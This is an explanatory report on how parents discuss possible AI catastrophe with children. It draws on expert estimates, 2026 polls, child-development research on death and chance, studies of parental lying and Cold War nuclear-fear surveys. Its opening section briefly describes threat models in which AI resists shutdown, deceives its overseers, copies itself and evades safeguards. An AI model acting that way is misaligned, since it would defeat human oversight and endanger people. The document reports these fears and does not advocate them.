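# How parents discuss the possibility of AI catastrophe with their children

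## What danger are parents being asked to explain, and how did it reach families?

In an AI catastrophe, advanced artificial intelligence kills very large numbers of people or permanently takes control from humanity. Human extinction is the extreme case. Some people who build AI systems think this could happen within the lifetime of today's children, while others who know the technology well think the idea is absurd. For years the dispute stayed mostly among specialists. In September 2026 it reached the general public within a few weeks, and parents had to decide what, if anything, to tell their children.

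The term "AI catastrophe" leaves out most of what families already worry about with AI, such as lost jobs, cheating at school or a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. Those concerns are real, but they require different conversations.

### How AI could escape human control

The campaign group ControlAI says in *What is AI Extinction Risk?* that AI companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning systems vastly smarter than the brightest person and more capable than any organization or country. Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behavior rule by rule, so a system can end up pursuing a different goal from the one they had in mind. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more money and computers, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist shutdown even if it hated no one. Axios' *AI's extinction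 debate breaks containment* reports that researchers fear such a system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and evade safeguards. Their greatest fear is that AI will begin to improve AI faster than people can understand or contain. People might then notice a mistake too late to correct it.

The best-known illustration is a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all matter on Earth into paperclips, people included. Neil Steinberg, a columnist at the Chicago Sun-Times, came across it after asking Google's chatbot Gemini how AI would kill everyone. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg complained that the answer was vague about how the AI "neutralizes" whatever is in its way. Children are likely to ask the same question. Researchers often reply that nobody can predict the moves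 of a much stronger chess player, only who will win. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes the machine will be the stronger player, which is a large part of what experts dispute.

AI could also lead to catastrophe in a more familiar way, by making it easier for people to do harm. Axios lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the crippling of infrastructure.

### How far experts disagree

Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Axios reported that in September 2026 Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction.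 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which may include outcomes less severe than extinction.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. But on 10 September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, Christiano expects permanent loss of control, in which case "most people could die." He made the statement while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's safety effort to reduce the risk.

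Others reject the whole picture. On 15 September, Nathan Hamiel, who writes the technology blog Perilous Tech, called the claim that humanity is heading for extinction soon "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026). Hamiel also referred readers to a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI. A week later, Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, drew on years of building and researching AI to argue that the headlines make more sense to readers who understand the ideologies of the tech world.

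Some of the disagreement also comes from suspicion about motives. Anthropic was weeks away from an expected share offering when Hubinger spoke, and Axios noted that many people took the post for either a blunder or fear marketing. Prominent researchers were giving similar estimates years earlier, which weakens the marketing theory but doesn't make the estimates right.

Nobody has measured these odds, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often things end badly. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the labs hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster before takeoff. Both interpretations have some merit, since the estimate is rough, but even a rough 10% would be an intolerable risk for a plane. A parent who repeats "ten percent"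 to a child is passing on one person's judgment, which the child will probably take for a fact.

### September 2026

Campaigners were already trying to reach ordinary people by the spring. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where video creators got advice on how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The creators usually covered romance novels, climate change or tech tips.

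Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in the second week of September. In a post on X, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Kohout quotes him as warning that "there is a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future." The post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios's count. Hubinger backed him publicly, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger's support probably alarmed people as much as the resignation did, because a senior safety researcher who still works at the company is much harder to discount than someone who has just left.

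The story spread quickly from there. Amodei published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). By 17 September the subject had reached the websites of local television stations. WTKR in Norfolk, Virginia, carried *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), whose summary warned that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. In the Chicago suburb of Northbrook, one of Steinberg's neighbors confided how worried she was, and another was storing freeze-dried food.

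*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published by CNN on 28 September, opens with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, DC. Kinder was walking home after dropping her 4-year-old off at school when she read the warnings on her phone and stopped, a block from the school. As a former Brookings Institution researcher who had started an organization on AI's effects on jobs, she already knew the idea that AI might upend society. But she told CNN, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

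A Turkish account of the same report, Kalaycı (2026), *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor*, describes several other women. Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child, but she hadn't considered superintelligent computers when her son was born three and a half years ago. Now her fear of them is constantly on her mind, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone else hostage. Some mothers have gone to online forums for support, and one from North Carolina traveled to Washington to press her representatives to halt AI development. Kinder wants to organize mothers politically and has suggested a group called "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk," a name that recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

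*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives three reasons why the public doesn't engage with talk of AI extinction: people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with information that has no personal reference point. A 4-year-old at a school door is such a reference point, which may partly explain why the warnings hit these women so hard after years in which most people ignored them. But the paper is about the general public, and a few women in a news story can't show how parents as a group reacted. Kalaycı's account describes what mothers feel and do, and has no advice on what to tell a child.

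### What adults fear, and what is known about the young

Kalaycı also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans believed that AI could pose a serious threat to humanity's existence, but gives neither the pollster nor the question. The figure may come from a CNN poll by the research firm SSRS, released on 24 September, though this is a guess. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reported that three quarters of Americans in that poll felt more fearful than hopeful about AI's rapid growth. The 64% figure is in line with other surveys from the same month, including a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, which Landymore describes, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites an earlier figure from a March 2025 YouGov poll.

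| Poll | Date | What respondents believed or felt | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, cited by the Future of Life Institute | March 2025 | Concern that AI could end humanity | 37% |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| Unnamed, cited by Kalaycı | September 2026 | AI could pose a serious threat to humanity's existence | 64% |
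| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a more exact figure, apparently from the Politico survey. Fear has very likely grown since early 2025, but the table can't show by how much because the pollsters asked different questions.

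Quinnipiac's 73% may include people who think extinction is very unlikely, since they could still be "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival. The Politico answers are more informative about how likely people think extinction is. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The party gap was modest, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate chance. A child is therefore likely to know both adults who are frightened and adults who dismiss the danger, sometimes in the same family.

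Adults also differ over which danger they have in mind. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

These surveys cover only adults, and the concerns that stand out among the youngest respondents are work and general harm. An earlier survey with almost the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from 30 March, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Gen Z (people born from about 1997 on) the most pessimistic. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, and that views had soured particularly among young adults. Neither result measures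 fear of extinction. Young adults who are gloomy about AI may be thinking about a first job. What a 10-year-old has heard on the playground may be quite different, and parents can only find out by asking.

### Staying silent, speaking first, and the evidence for either

Omission means leaving a truth unsaid, while lying means saying something one believes is false. A father who has read Hubinger's post and doesn't mention it to his daughter is omitting something. If she asks whether any scientists think AI could kill everyone and he says no, he is lying. Unprompted disclosure means telling a child about the danger when the child has not asked and has shown no sign of having heard of it. Parents who decide against unprompted disclosure are choosing omission, at least for a while, and can do so without lying.

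Some of the evidence on which choice is better for children is direct, meaning it is about AI catastrophe itself. It includes the polls, the CNN report, accounts by parents in AI safety of what they tell their own children, and therapists' reports of adults anxious about AI. This evidence is recent, but it consists of opinions and individual stories. No study appears to have compared different ways of telling children about AI catastrophe, or compared telling them with staying silent.

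Borrowed evidence comes from research on other threats, chiefly nuclear war, climate change and frightening news, and from clinical work with anxious children. It is indirect even when the original studies are good, but it is relevant because frightened children want to know much the same thing about any threat, which is whether their family will be all right. The comparison is weaker for the facts a parent has to explain. During the Cold War everyone agreed that nuclear weapons existed and what they could do to a city, and on climate change a parent can point to a broad scientific consensus. With AI, experts disagree about whether the danger is real. Research on the older threats is therefore a better guide to how children respond to a worried parent than to what that parent should tell them is true.

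## What does honesty mean for a child of four, eight, twelve or sixteen?

Age-appropriate honesty means that parents say only what they believe is true, in an amount and form the child can understand and bear. To understand the sentence "There is a small chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years", a child has to know what death is, that unlikely things can still happen, and roughly how long twenty years is. Children learn these things at different ages, and two children in the same class can be years apart.

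Psychologists have studied most of these abilities, and what happens when adults lie to children, using topics such as dead grandparents, pickle-flavored ice cream and a false promise of candy. None of these studies was about AI catastrophe, so applying their findings to it requires extrapolation.

### What children understand about death

*Children's understanding of death* (Speece and Brent, 1984), a review of research, concluded that most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand three things about death between the ages of 5 and 7: a dead person can't come back to life (irreversibility), the body stops working (nonfunctionality) and all living things die (universality). Psychologists once thought that children couldn't understand death until they were 9 or 10, but that changed when researchers split the idea into parts and asked about each one.

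Later researchers added causality, the knowledge that people die because something in the body breaks down. In *Children's and adults' understanding of death* (2018), Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues asked 93 British children and 43 adults questions such as "Can a dead person ever become a living person?" The table shows the percentage in each age group who gave biological answers with no religious or spiritual element.

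| What the person understands | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–9 | Ages 10–11 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people die | 53% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| All living things die | 42% | 64% | 86% | 93% |
| Death is permanent | 68% | 74% | 47% | 96% |
| Body and mind stop working | 68% | 60% | 38% | 100% |
| Death comes from a breakdown in the body | 5% | 30% | 52% | 100% |

Many of the older children had picked up ideas about heaven or souls and held them alongside the biology, so the dip at 10 and 11 doesn't mean that children forget what they knew. The youngest group had only 19 children, so each child accounts for about five percentage points in its figures.

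Still, nearly half of the 4- and 5-year-olds didn't say that all people die. A child who doesn't yet know that everyone dies eventually can't understand that everyone might die at once. Young children can also have strange ideas about being dead. Of the 31 children who gave non-biological answers about the body and mind stopping, 29 thought that a dead person can dream. Ideas about death still vary widely in the teens. *The Concept of Death in Midwestern Children and Youth*, an older study of 598 young people by McIntire, Angle and Struempler, found that 20% of those aged 13 to 16 believed they would still be aware after death, 60% expected some spiritual continuation and 20% thought that death ends everything. Teenagers with these different beliefs would understand the same words about extinction differently.

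Parents can't easily guess how much their child understands about death. Panagiotaki and colleagues found that intelligence test scores and the death of a relative, which 60% of the children had experienced, made almost no difference to that understanding. The family's religion, income and education mattered more. This fits the view in *Children's Emerging Understanding of Death* (Menendez, Hernandez and Rosengren, 2020) that children build their idea of death partly from what their families tell them. Many parents report questions from the age of about three, including practical ones like "How old are you when you die?" Children mostly ask about the biology of death, but parents often give religious answers. Few children are new to the subject, because three quarters of the top animated children's films contain a death.

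Knowing more about death doesn't seem to make young children more afraid of it. Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, interviewed 90 children aged 4 to 8 and found that those with a more mature understanding of death feared it less, even after allowing for age and general anxiety. They measured understanding and fear at the same time, so they can't show that explaining death calms a child. When explaining ordinary death, a parent can truthfully tell a 6-year-old that most people die when they are very old and that somebody will always look after her. Neither reassurance would hold in an AI catastrophe, so the finding supports plain talk about death more than plain talk about the end of the world.

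### Chance, fiction and the future

Two decades of experiments, reviewed in *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), suggest that small children are less credulous than adults often assume. In the first experiment, 4- to 6-year-olds mostly said that unlikely events, such as owning a pet zebra or drinking onion juice, could not happen in real life. Eight-year-olds were more open to such events but still accepted them much less often than adults did. The children understood the question, since they knew that people can eat apples and can't walk through brick walls. Researchers have found the same pattern in China and Iran, and when asking about unfamiliar machines such as voice changers and motion detectors.

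A 4-year-old who hears that a computer might take over the world may just say that it can't, but she may still be afraid. Children who calmly tell an interviewer that improbable things can't happen also worry about monsters in the closet. Goulding and colleagues deal with what children think is possible, not what frightens them.

By 4 or 5, most children understand that fantastical events don't happen in real life. AI catastrophe sounds like a film, so a 6-year-old who puts it in the same category as dragons is applying a sensible rule. Some well-informed adults reason in much the same way. Young children also often deny that people can break moral rules, even rules they have broken themselves. A 5-year-old might think Jacob Coxon's accusation that AI companies are gambling with people's lives can't be true, because doing that would be very naughty.

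Children accept improbable events more easily when they have heard of a similar event or when a parent reasons aloud about how such things could happen. For example, they are readier to believe in a pet zebra after hearing about somebody's pet elephant. In one study, parents read a picture book with their 4- or 6-year-olds, and some speculated that a lion might become a pet if its owner tamed it as a baby. The children of those who speculated were more likely to judge improbable events possible. Reasoning aloud is normally a good habit, but a father who explains step by step how an AI could escape its makers is probably also making the escape more believable, so this makes sense only if he wants that result.

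Children understand chance better than one might expect. When researchers show them a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that a person could pull out the red marble without looking. Goulding and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the children can see every possible outcome. A parent could use marbles to explain a small chance to an 8-year-old, and the child would very likely understand. But the bag would be much more exact than anything experts know about AI, since nobody can say how many red marbles to put in.

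Time is harder for children to understand. Preschoolers are still learning what "yesterday" and "next week" mean, and most children learn to handle calendar years only gradually during primary school. Twenty years is five times a 4-year-old's life so far, a little more than a 16-year-old's, and less than half of a 46-year-old parent's. Putting a danger in the future can also make it more believable. Children aged 5 to 8 were more willing to say that events could happen in the future than that they had happened in the past, and the difference was clearest when older children judged impossible events such as becoming invisible.

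Age explains only part of this. Children also differ in whether they question the first answer that comes to mind, which psychologists test with riddles such as "What do cows drink?" (The tempting answer is milk.) Children who get the riddles right are better at telling the improbable from the impossible, even compared with others their age. A thoughtful 6-year-old may take a remote danger more seriously than an impulsive 8-year-old.

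### "A small chance within twenty years" at four ages

A child's existing fears also affect what she hears. Clinicians describe a rough sequence in which preschoolers tend to fear separation, the dark, animals and imaginary creatures. In the primary school years, fears shift to things that do happen, such as burglars, storms, injury and the death of a parent. From about twelve, exams, friendships and embarrassment matter more, though many teenagers also worry about the state of the world. These are averages, and plenty of 10-year-olds are still afraid of the dark. A child who becomes afraid of AI will probably connect it to something she already fears.

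A four-year-old understands very little of the sentence. "Small chance" and "twenty years" mean almost nothing to her, which leaves "kill everyone" and the look on her parent's face. She may announce that computers can't do that and go back to her toys, or she may think it is about tonight, and whether Mommy will be there in the morning. It is hard to predict which, and either way she hasn't understood what her parent meant.

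An eight-year-old will probably understand most of the words but misjudge how much weight to give them. He knows that death is permanent, and he can follow the example with the marbles. Twenty years means "when I'm grown up," which is real to him, but he has no clear sense of how long that is. Children his age fear real disasters, so he may remember the disaster and forget that it was unlikely. He is also likely to ask how it would happen, since children's questions about death are often about its causes. His parents may find that question harder to answer than whether it will happen.

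Most twelve-year-olds can work out that they will be 32 in twenty years, and that "ten percent" means one in ten. But they will probably treat that figure like a percentage in a math lesson, which comes from counting something. They can also look things up and compare what they find with what their parents told them.

For a sixteen-year-old, the twenty years cover nearly everything he is being told to prepare for, including university, a first job and perhaps children. He can understand the sentence about as well as an adult can, but he may still misjudge the risk. In 2000, researchers led by Baruch Fischhoff analyzed a national survey of Americans aged 15 and 16 and found that the teenagers greatly overestimated their chance of dying soon. Many had answered "50%," which people often use to mean that they have no idea. A teenager who hears that there is "some chance" of extinction may privately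 assume a far higher figure than his parent had in mind. He may also draw practical conclusions that a younger child wouldn't, such as that there is no point in studying for exams.

### Do parents' lies do harm?

If the truth is this hard to get across, a kind lie may look like the better choice, and many parents tell them. In 2009 the psychologists Gail Heyman, Diem Luu and Kang Lee published early research on what they called "parenting by lying," in which parents lie to influence how their children feel or behave. They asked adults to recall the lies their parents had told them, and asked parents about the lies they told. *Parenting by lying and children's lying to parents* (Low, Kyeong and Setoh, 2023) reports that in a later study by Heyman and others, 84% of American parents and 98% of Chinese parents said they had told at least one lie to get a child to obey. White lies, which parents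 tell to make a child feel good, were less common, at 67% of American, 71% of Chinese and 83% of Singaporean parents.

Those figures include anyone who has ever done it, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said their parents had lied often. Parents who felt strongly about teaching honesty were just as likely as others to admit to lying. Some of the lies were meant to keep children safe. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* (Santos, Zanette and colleagues, 2017) describes the first published work on the subject, in which Mayan farmers in southern Mexico told their children about rabid animals so that they wouldn't wander off the farm.

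The best evidence that lying to children changes how they behave comes from *Follow the liar* (Hays and Carver, 2014), an experiment that tested whether children would be less honest after an adult had lied to them. According to The New Republic's *Lying to Your Kids—Even for Good Reasons—Will Turn Them Into Liars*, the researchers randomly assigned 186 children to two groups. An experimenter brought one group into the room with a false promise of candy and truthfully told the other that there was a fun game to play. In the game, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, each child sat facing away from the experimenter and guessed what a toy was from a sound. At the third toy, the experimenter told the child not to peek and left the room. When the experimenter returned, they asked the child to promise to tell the truth, then asked whether the child had peeked.

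In UC San Diego's *lied to children more likely to cheat and lie*, about 60% of the children aged 5 to 7 who had heard the truth peeked, and about 60% of those peekers lied about it. Among those who had heard the lie, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of the peekers lied. Multiplied together, these figures mean that about 36% of the first group both peeked and lied, compared with roughly 70% of the second. Among preschoolers, the experimenter's lie made no difference. Science News' *Telling kids lies may teach them to lie* reports one explanation, that 3- and 4-year-olds may not recognize a lie or may take it for a mistake. Carver suggests that the older children may have copied the adult, decided that they owed no honesty to a liar, or concluded that everybody there told lies.

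Because Hays and Carver assigned the children at random, the lie very probably caused the difference. But the liar was a stranger, the lie was about candy, and the researchers looked only at the next few minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether a parent who has been truthful for years could tell one lie without much damage, or would do more damage because the child expected the truth.

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study longer-term effects. *Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes* (Setoh, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) drew on answers from 377 young adults in Singapore, most of them from a developmental psychology class. Participants marked which of 16 common parental lies they remembered hearing. They also reported how often they now lied to their parents, and answered questions about aggression and rule-breaking, anxiety and depression,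 and selfish or impulsive traits.

Those who remembered more lies tended to report slightly more problems. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was .19 with aggression and rule-breaking, .18 with lying to parents and .12 with selfish and impulsive traits. With anxiety and depression it was .09, too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people. Santos and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in a sample of only women.

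Neither survey can show that the lies caused the problems, as Setoh and colleagues acknowledge, and they give several other explanations. People who lie a lot may be quicker to remember being lied to. Troubled children may lie more because they have more punishment to avoid. Parents who lie often may also be harsher or less responsive, which could cause the problems instead. Participants were recalling events from 10 to 15 years earlier, and a later falling-out with a parent could distort those memories. Since each participant answered every questionnaire, a gloomy or self-critical person might score high on all of them.

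A more basic problem for a parent wondering what to say about AI is that the 16 lies were about eating, leaving or staying, misbehavior and spending money. A threat such as "I'll leave you here if you don't come now" may affect a child quite differently from a lie that comforts her.

Low and colleagues come closer, because they separated lies parents tell to make children obey from white lies. They surveyed 564 parents and their 11- and 12-year-old children in Singapore. Children who reported being told more lies to make them obey also lied more to their parents. With white lies, the link appeared only among children who had some doubt about what their parents told them. This too is a correlation, and other researchers have found no link between parents' lies and children's. The white lies in the survey were also mild, such as praise for a poor performance. But the result makes sense, since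 a child is unlikely to learn from a lie she doesn't notice. If it also holds for frightening subjects, a comforting lie is riskiest with a child who already suspects the truth. By twelve, that may be most children who ask about AI.

### Lying, omitting, simplifying and promising

Parents who feel that they can't be "completely honest" with a small child often mean something milder than lying. Some would rather not mention AI at all, which isn't a lie but has its own risk. *How Young Children Deal with Death* (Panagiotaki, Seeley and Nobes, 2018) warns that children who don't get truthful information fill the gaps themselves, often with something more frightening than the truth. This is expert opinion about death and illness, and it applies best to a child who has noticed that something is wrong, such as an 8-year-old whose parents stop talking whenever he walks in, rather than to a 4-year-old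 who has never heard of AI.

Simplifying means saying something true with most of the detail left out, as all teaching for children does. Parents can check whether they have done this by imagining the child learning the rest at sixteen. They simplified if the full story adds to what she heard at six, and misled her if it contradicts what she heard. "People are working on making AI safe" passes this check, but "The scientists have fixed it" fails, although it is just as short and easy to understand.

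A promise about something the parent cannot know is harder to classify. A father who says "I promise AI will never hurt you" may mean it sincerely, in which case he isn't lying in the ordinary sense, but he is claiming knowledge and control that he doesn't have. Skeptical parents can overstate what they know as easily as frightened ones. A mother who agrees with Nathan Hamiel that the extinction talk is preposterous is being honest when she tells her daughter that she doesn't believe it. She goes too far only if she says that every expert agrees with her.

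### Testing "Nothing bad will happen"

The philosopher Sissela Bok discussed lies told to people for their own good in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978). She starts from a presumption against lying, and argues that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful way to achieve the same goal. If there is none, the lie needs reasons that would satisfy reasonable people in open discussion, including people who might be lied to.

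Bok is sympathetic to parents. Young children can't always cope with what they hear, and it is natural to soften frightening news for them. But she worries that parents can easily use this excuse for other lies. Parents who lie for a child's good are judging their own case, and often they are also sparing themselves a difficult conversation. They tend to overrate the good the lie will do and underrate the chance that the child will find out. People with power over others are also too quick to imagine that those others would consent to being lied to, as when a parent says that the child would agree to the lie if she could understand it.

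There is a serious case for telling a young child a comforting lie. Lying to an adult is wrong largely because it interferes with the adult's own decisions. A 4-year-old has no decision to make about AI. She can't vote, change her plans or prepare for anything, so the truth would only frighten her. Parents already overrule small children for their own good when they take them for vaccinations or hold their hands near traffic, and a comforting lie is gentler than either. A woman who learns that her father falsely reassured her when she was four is more likely to be touched than angry. Setoh and colleagues' 2023 review also raises the possibility that lies told out of kindness are associated with better self-esteem, though nobody has tested this.

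"Nothing bad will happen" is a good test of both positions because parents say it all the time and nobody believes it literally. To a frightened 4-year-old at bedtime, the words probably mean something like "you are safe and I am here," which is true even if her parent takes the danger seriously. If her father believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years, and that risk is spread evenly, the chance on any given night is about one in 70,000. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, the chance tonight is even lower.

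The case for a kind lie is strongest when a child is four, but that is also when parents need it least. A father can tell his daughter that she is safe tonight and that he is staying close by, which should comfort her just as well as the lie. He passes Bok's first test by finding a truthful way to comfort her. If he blurts out "nothing bad will happen" at three in the morning instead, he has done nothing terrible, but it is a poor habit, mainly because he may keep saying it as she gets older.

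The sentence is weaker by the time a child is eight. A boy of that age has probably seen bad things happen after an adult said they wouldn't, and the children in Hays and Carver's experiment who reacted to a lie were younger than he is. He may still want to hear it, and it may still get him to sleep, but he can now remember the promise and hold his father to it.

The defense for telling a child that nothing bad will happen mostly fails at twelve. A girl who asks about AI has usually heard something, and after September 2026 she can find a senior researcher at a leading AI company saying that AI could kill everyone. If her mother tells her that nothing bad will happen, she has to decide whether her mother is ignorant or hiding something. Either conclusion makes her mother less able to help the next time she is frightened.

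The argument that a child has no decisions to make no longer applies at sixteen. A sixteen-year-old is choosing what to study and what sort of life to aim for, and he may want to do something about AI himself. He will also hear "nothing bad will happen" as a forecast, and nobody knows enough to make it. If his mother thinks the danger is remote, she can tell him so and explain why. If she is frightened, she can admit that she doesn't know what will happen, which is less comforting than a promise, but he is old enough to know she couldn't keep one.

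## What happened when parents talked, or kept silent, about nuclear war and climate change?

During the Cold War, parents also had to decide what to tell their children about a danger that might kill everyone, and most seem to have said little. In a 1983 survey of California students, 51% had never talked with their parents about nuclear war, although more than half expected one in their lifetimes. Parents later faced a similar decision about climate change.

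All of this evidence is about threats other than AI. Much of it also leaves out what parents most need to know, because researchers in the 1980s usually asked whether children were afraid but seldom what their parents had told them.

### Were children really afraid of nuclear war?

Psychologists took up the subject after the Berlin crisis of 1961. Escalona (1964) asked 311 children how the world might be different in the future, and 70% brought up war or peace although the question mentioned neither. Few researchers followed this up until 1977, when the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

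John Mack and William Beardslee of Harvard Medical School led the task force's research on young people. They gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in three cities between 1978 and 1980 (Beardslee, 1986, *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*). The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that most of the 1980 group thought a nuclear war was possible and a substantial minority thought it likely. About 40% of the students knew about the danger by age 12. They had usually learned of it from the media or at school, not from their parents. One student wrote that the threat "has shown me how stupid some adults can be."

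These results soon reached Congress. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) describes a House committee hearing where three children testified despite strong objections from the committee's Republicans. "I want a future, too," said Jessica Fiedler, an 11-year-old from Iowa.

The first survey was a weak basis for claims about American children, as Beardslee acknowledges. The researchers didn't choose schools systematically, so nobody can tell how well the students represented others their age. The questionnaire also asked only about nuclear matters, so a student who spent a class period on it could easily work out what the researchers were interested in. She may sincerely write that nuclear war frightens her without having thought about it for months, and the questionnaire couldn't show whether she worried more about her grades.

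Later researchers tried to fix these problems by drawing better samples, hiding the nuclear question among others, or letting students name their own worries. The table shows some of the surveys in Beardslee's review.

| Where | Who took part | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1982 | High school seniors at about 130 schools | How often they worried about each of several national problems | 31% of boys often worried about nuclear war |
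| California, 1983 | 913 students aged 11–19 | How much they worried about each of 20 things | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
| Chicago area, 1983–84 | 356 high school juniors | What problems the world faced | About a fifth raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Toronto, 1984 | Over 1,000 students in grades 9–13 | To name their three greatest worries, then rate nine listed ones | 51% named war and peace; 63% rated nuclear war very important |
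| Finland, early 1980s | 6,851 people aged 12–18 | To name their three main fears | 81% named war |

How researchers asked the question affected the answers. In Toronto, more students rated nuclear war as very important when it appeared on a list than raised war and peace on their own. The low Chicago figure also came from an open question. But leading questions can't explain the Finnish result, because young people there wrote down their own fears in a postal survey about health habits. War may have felt closer in Finland, which has a long border with Russia.

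The strongest evidence that fear grew comes from American high school seniors, because Jerald Bachman and colleagues asked a new national sample the same question every year. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982, and the share of girls rose similarly. By 1982 more than a third of seniors agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be "the fate of all mankind within my lifetime." Most of them also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

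Nuclear war was rarely a child's main worry. The California students worried most about a parent's death, then about bad grades, then about nuclear war. The Toronto students also put a parent's death first when they rated a list of worries. This fits what clinicians say about children's fears, and it suggests that a child who asks about the end of the world may mainly be worried about her parents.

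### Did adults put the fear there?

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, doubted that questionnaires could show what the bomb meant in a child's life. According to The Harvard Crimson, Coles talked to about 100 children 25 to 30 times each and to another 200 about five times. Some well-off children were afraid of the bomb, especially those whose parents belonged to the antinuclear movement. Poor children in Boston's Roxbury neighborhood talked instead about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. Coles wanted researchers to ask which children were frightened, where they lived and what else was happening to them.

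Mack and Beardslee largely accepted the point about method. They had already written that their questionnaire couldn't show how the nuclear threat ranked against other concerns, and Mack called for longer interviews and studies of how families dealt with the threat. But Beardslee complained that Coles's report didn't explain how the children were chosen or how many interviews the published examples came from, which makes it hard to tell how typical those examples were.

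The surveys give mixed support to Coles's claim about class. In Escalona's study, poorer children mostly raised war less often, as he would have expected. But in Bachman's surveys, seniors who didn't plan to attend college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of Black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34% of white seniors. This is weaker evidence against Coles than Beardslee takes it to be, because a teenager can expect annihilation but worry day to day about more immediate problems, such as rent. The Toronto survey is stronger evidence against Coles, because the students who felt afraid every day came from poorer families on average, and their parents were no more likely than others to have been politically active.

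Other critics thought that adults were causing the fear they claimed to have discovered. The best-known attack was "Terrorizing Children," a 1985 article in Commentary by the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn. According to Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education*, they argued that amateurs had carried out the surveys for a political purpose and that frightened adults were passing their fear on to children. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* had accepted polls in which teenagers were more worried than adults, but it said the "real culprit" was the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons.

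The critics' best examples came from schools. *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, quotes letters by 10- to 12-year-olds whose teachers had made them read *Warday*, a novel about life after a nuclear attack. One child hoped there would be no war "because I haven't gotten past 14 yet." Another prayed to be lucky and die. The letters were chosen to shock readers, so they can't show how most pupils reacted, but they do show that a lesson meant to inform can leave a 10-year-old with terrifying images and nothing to do about them.

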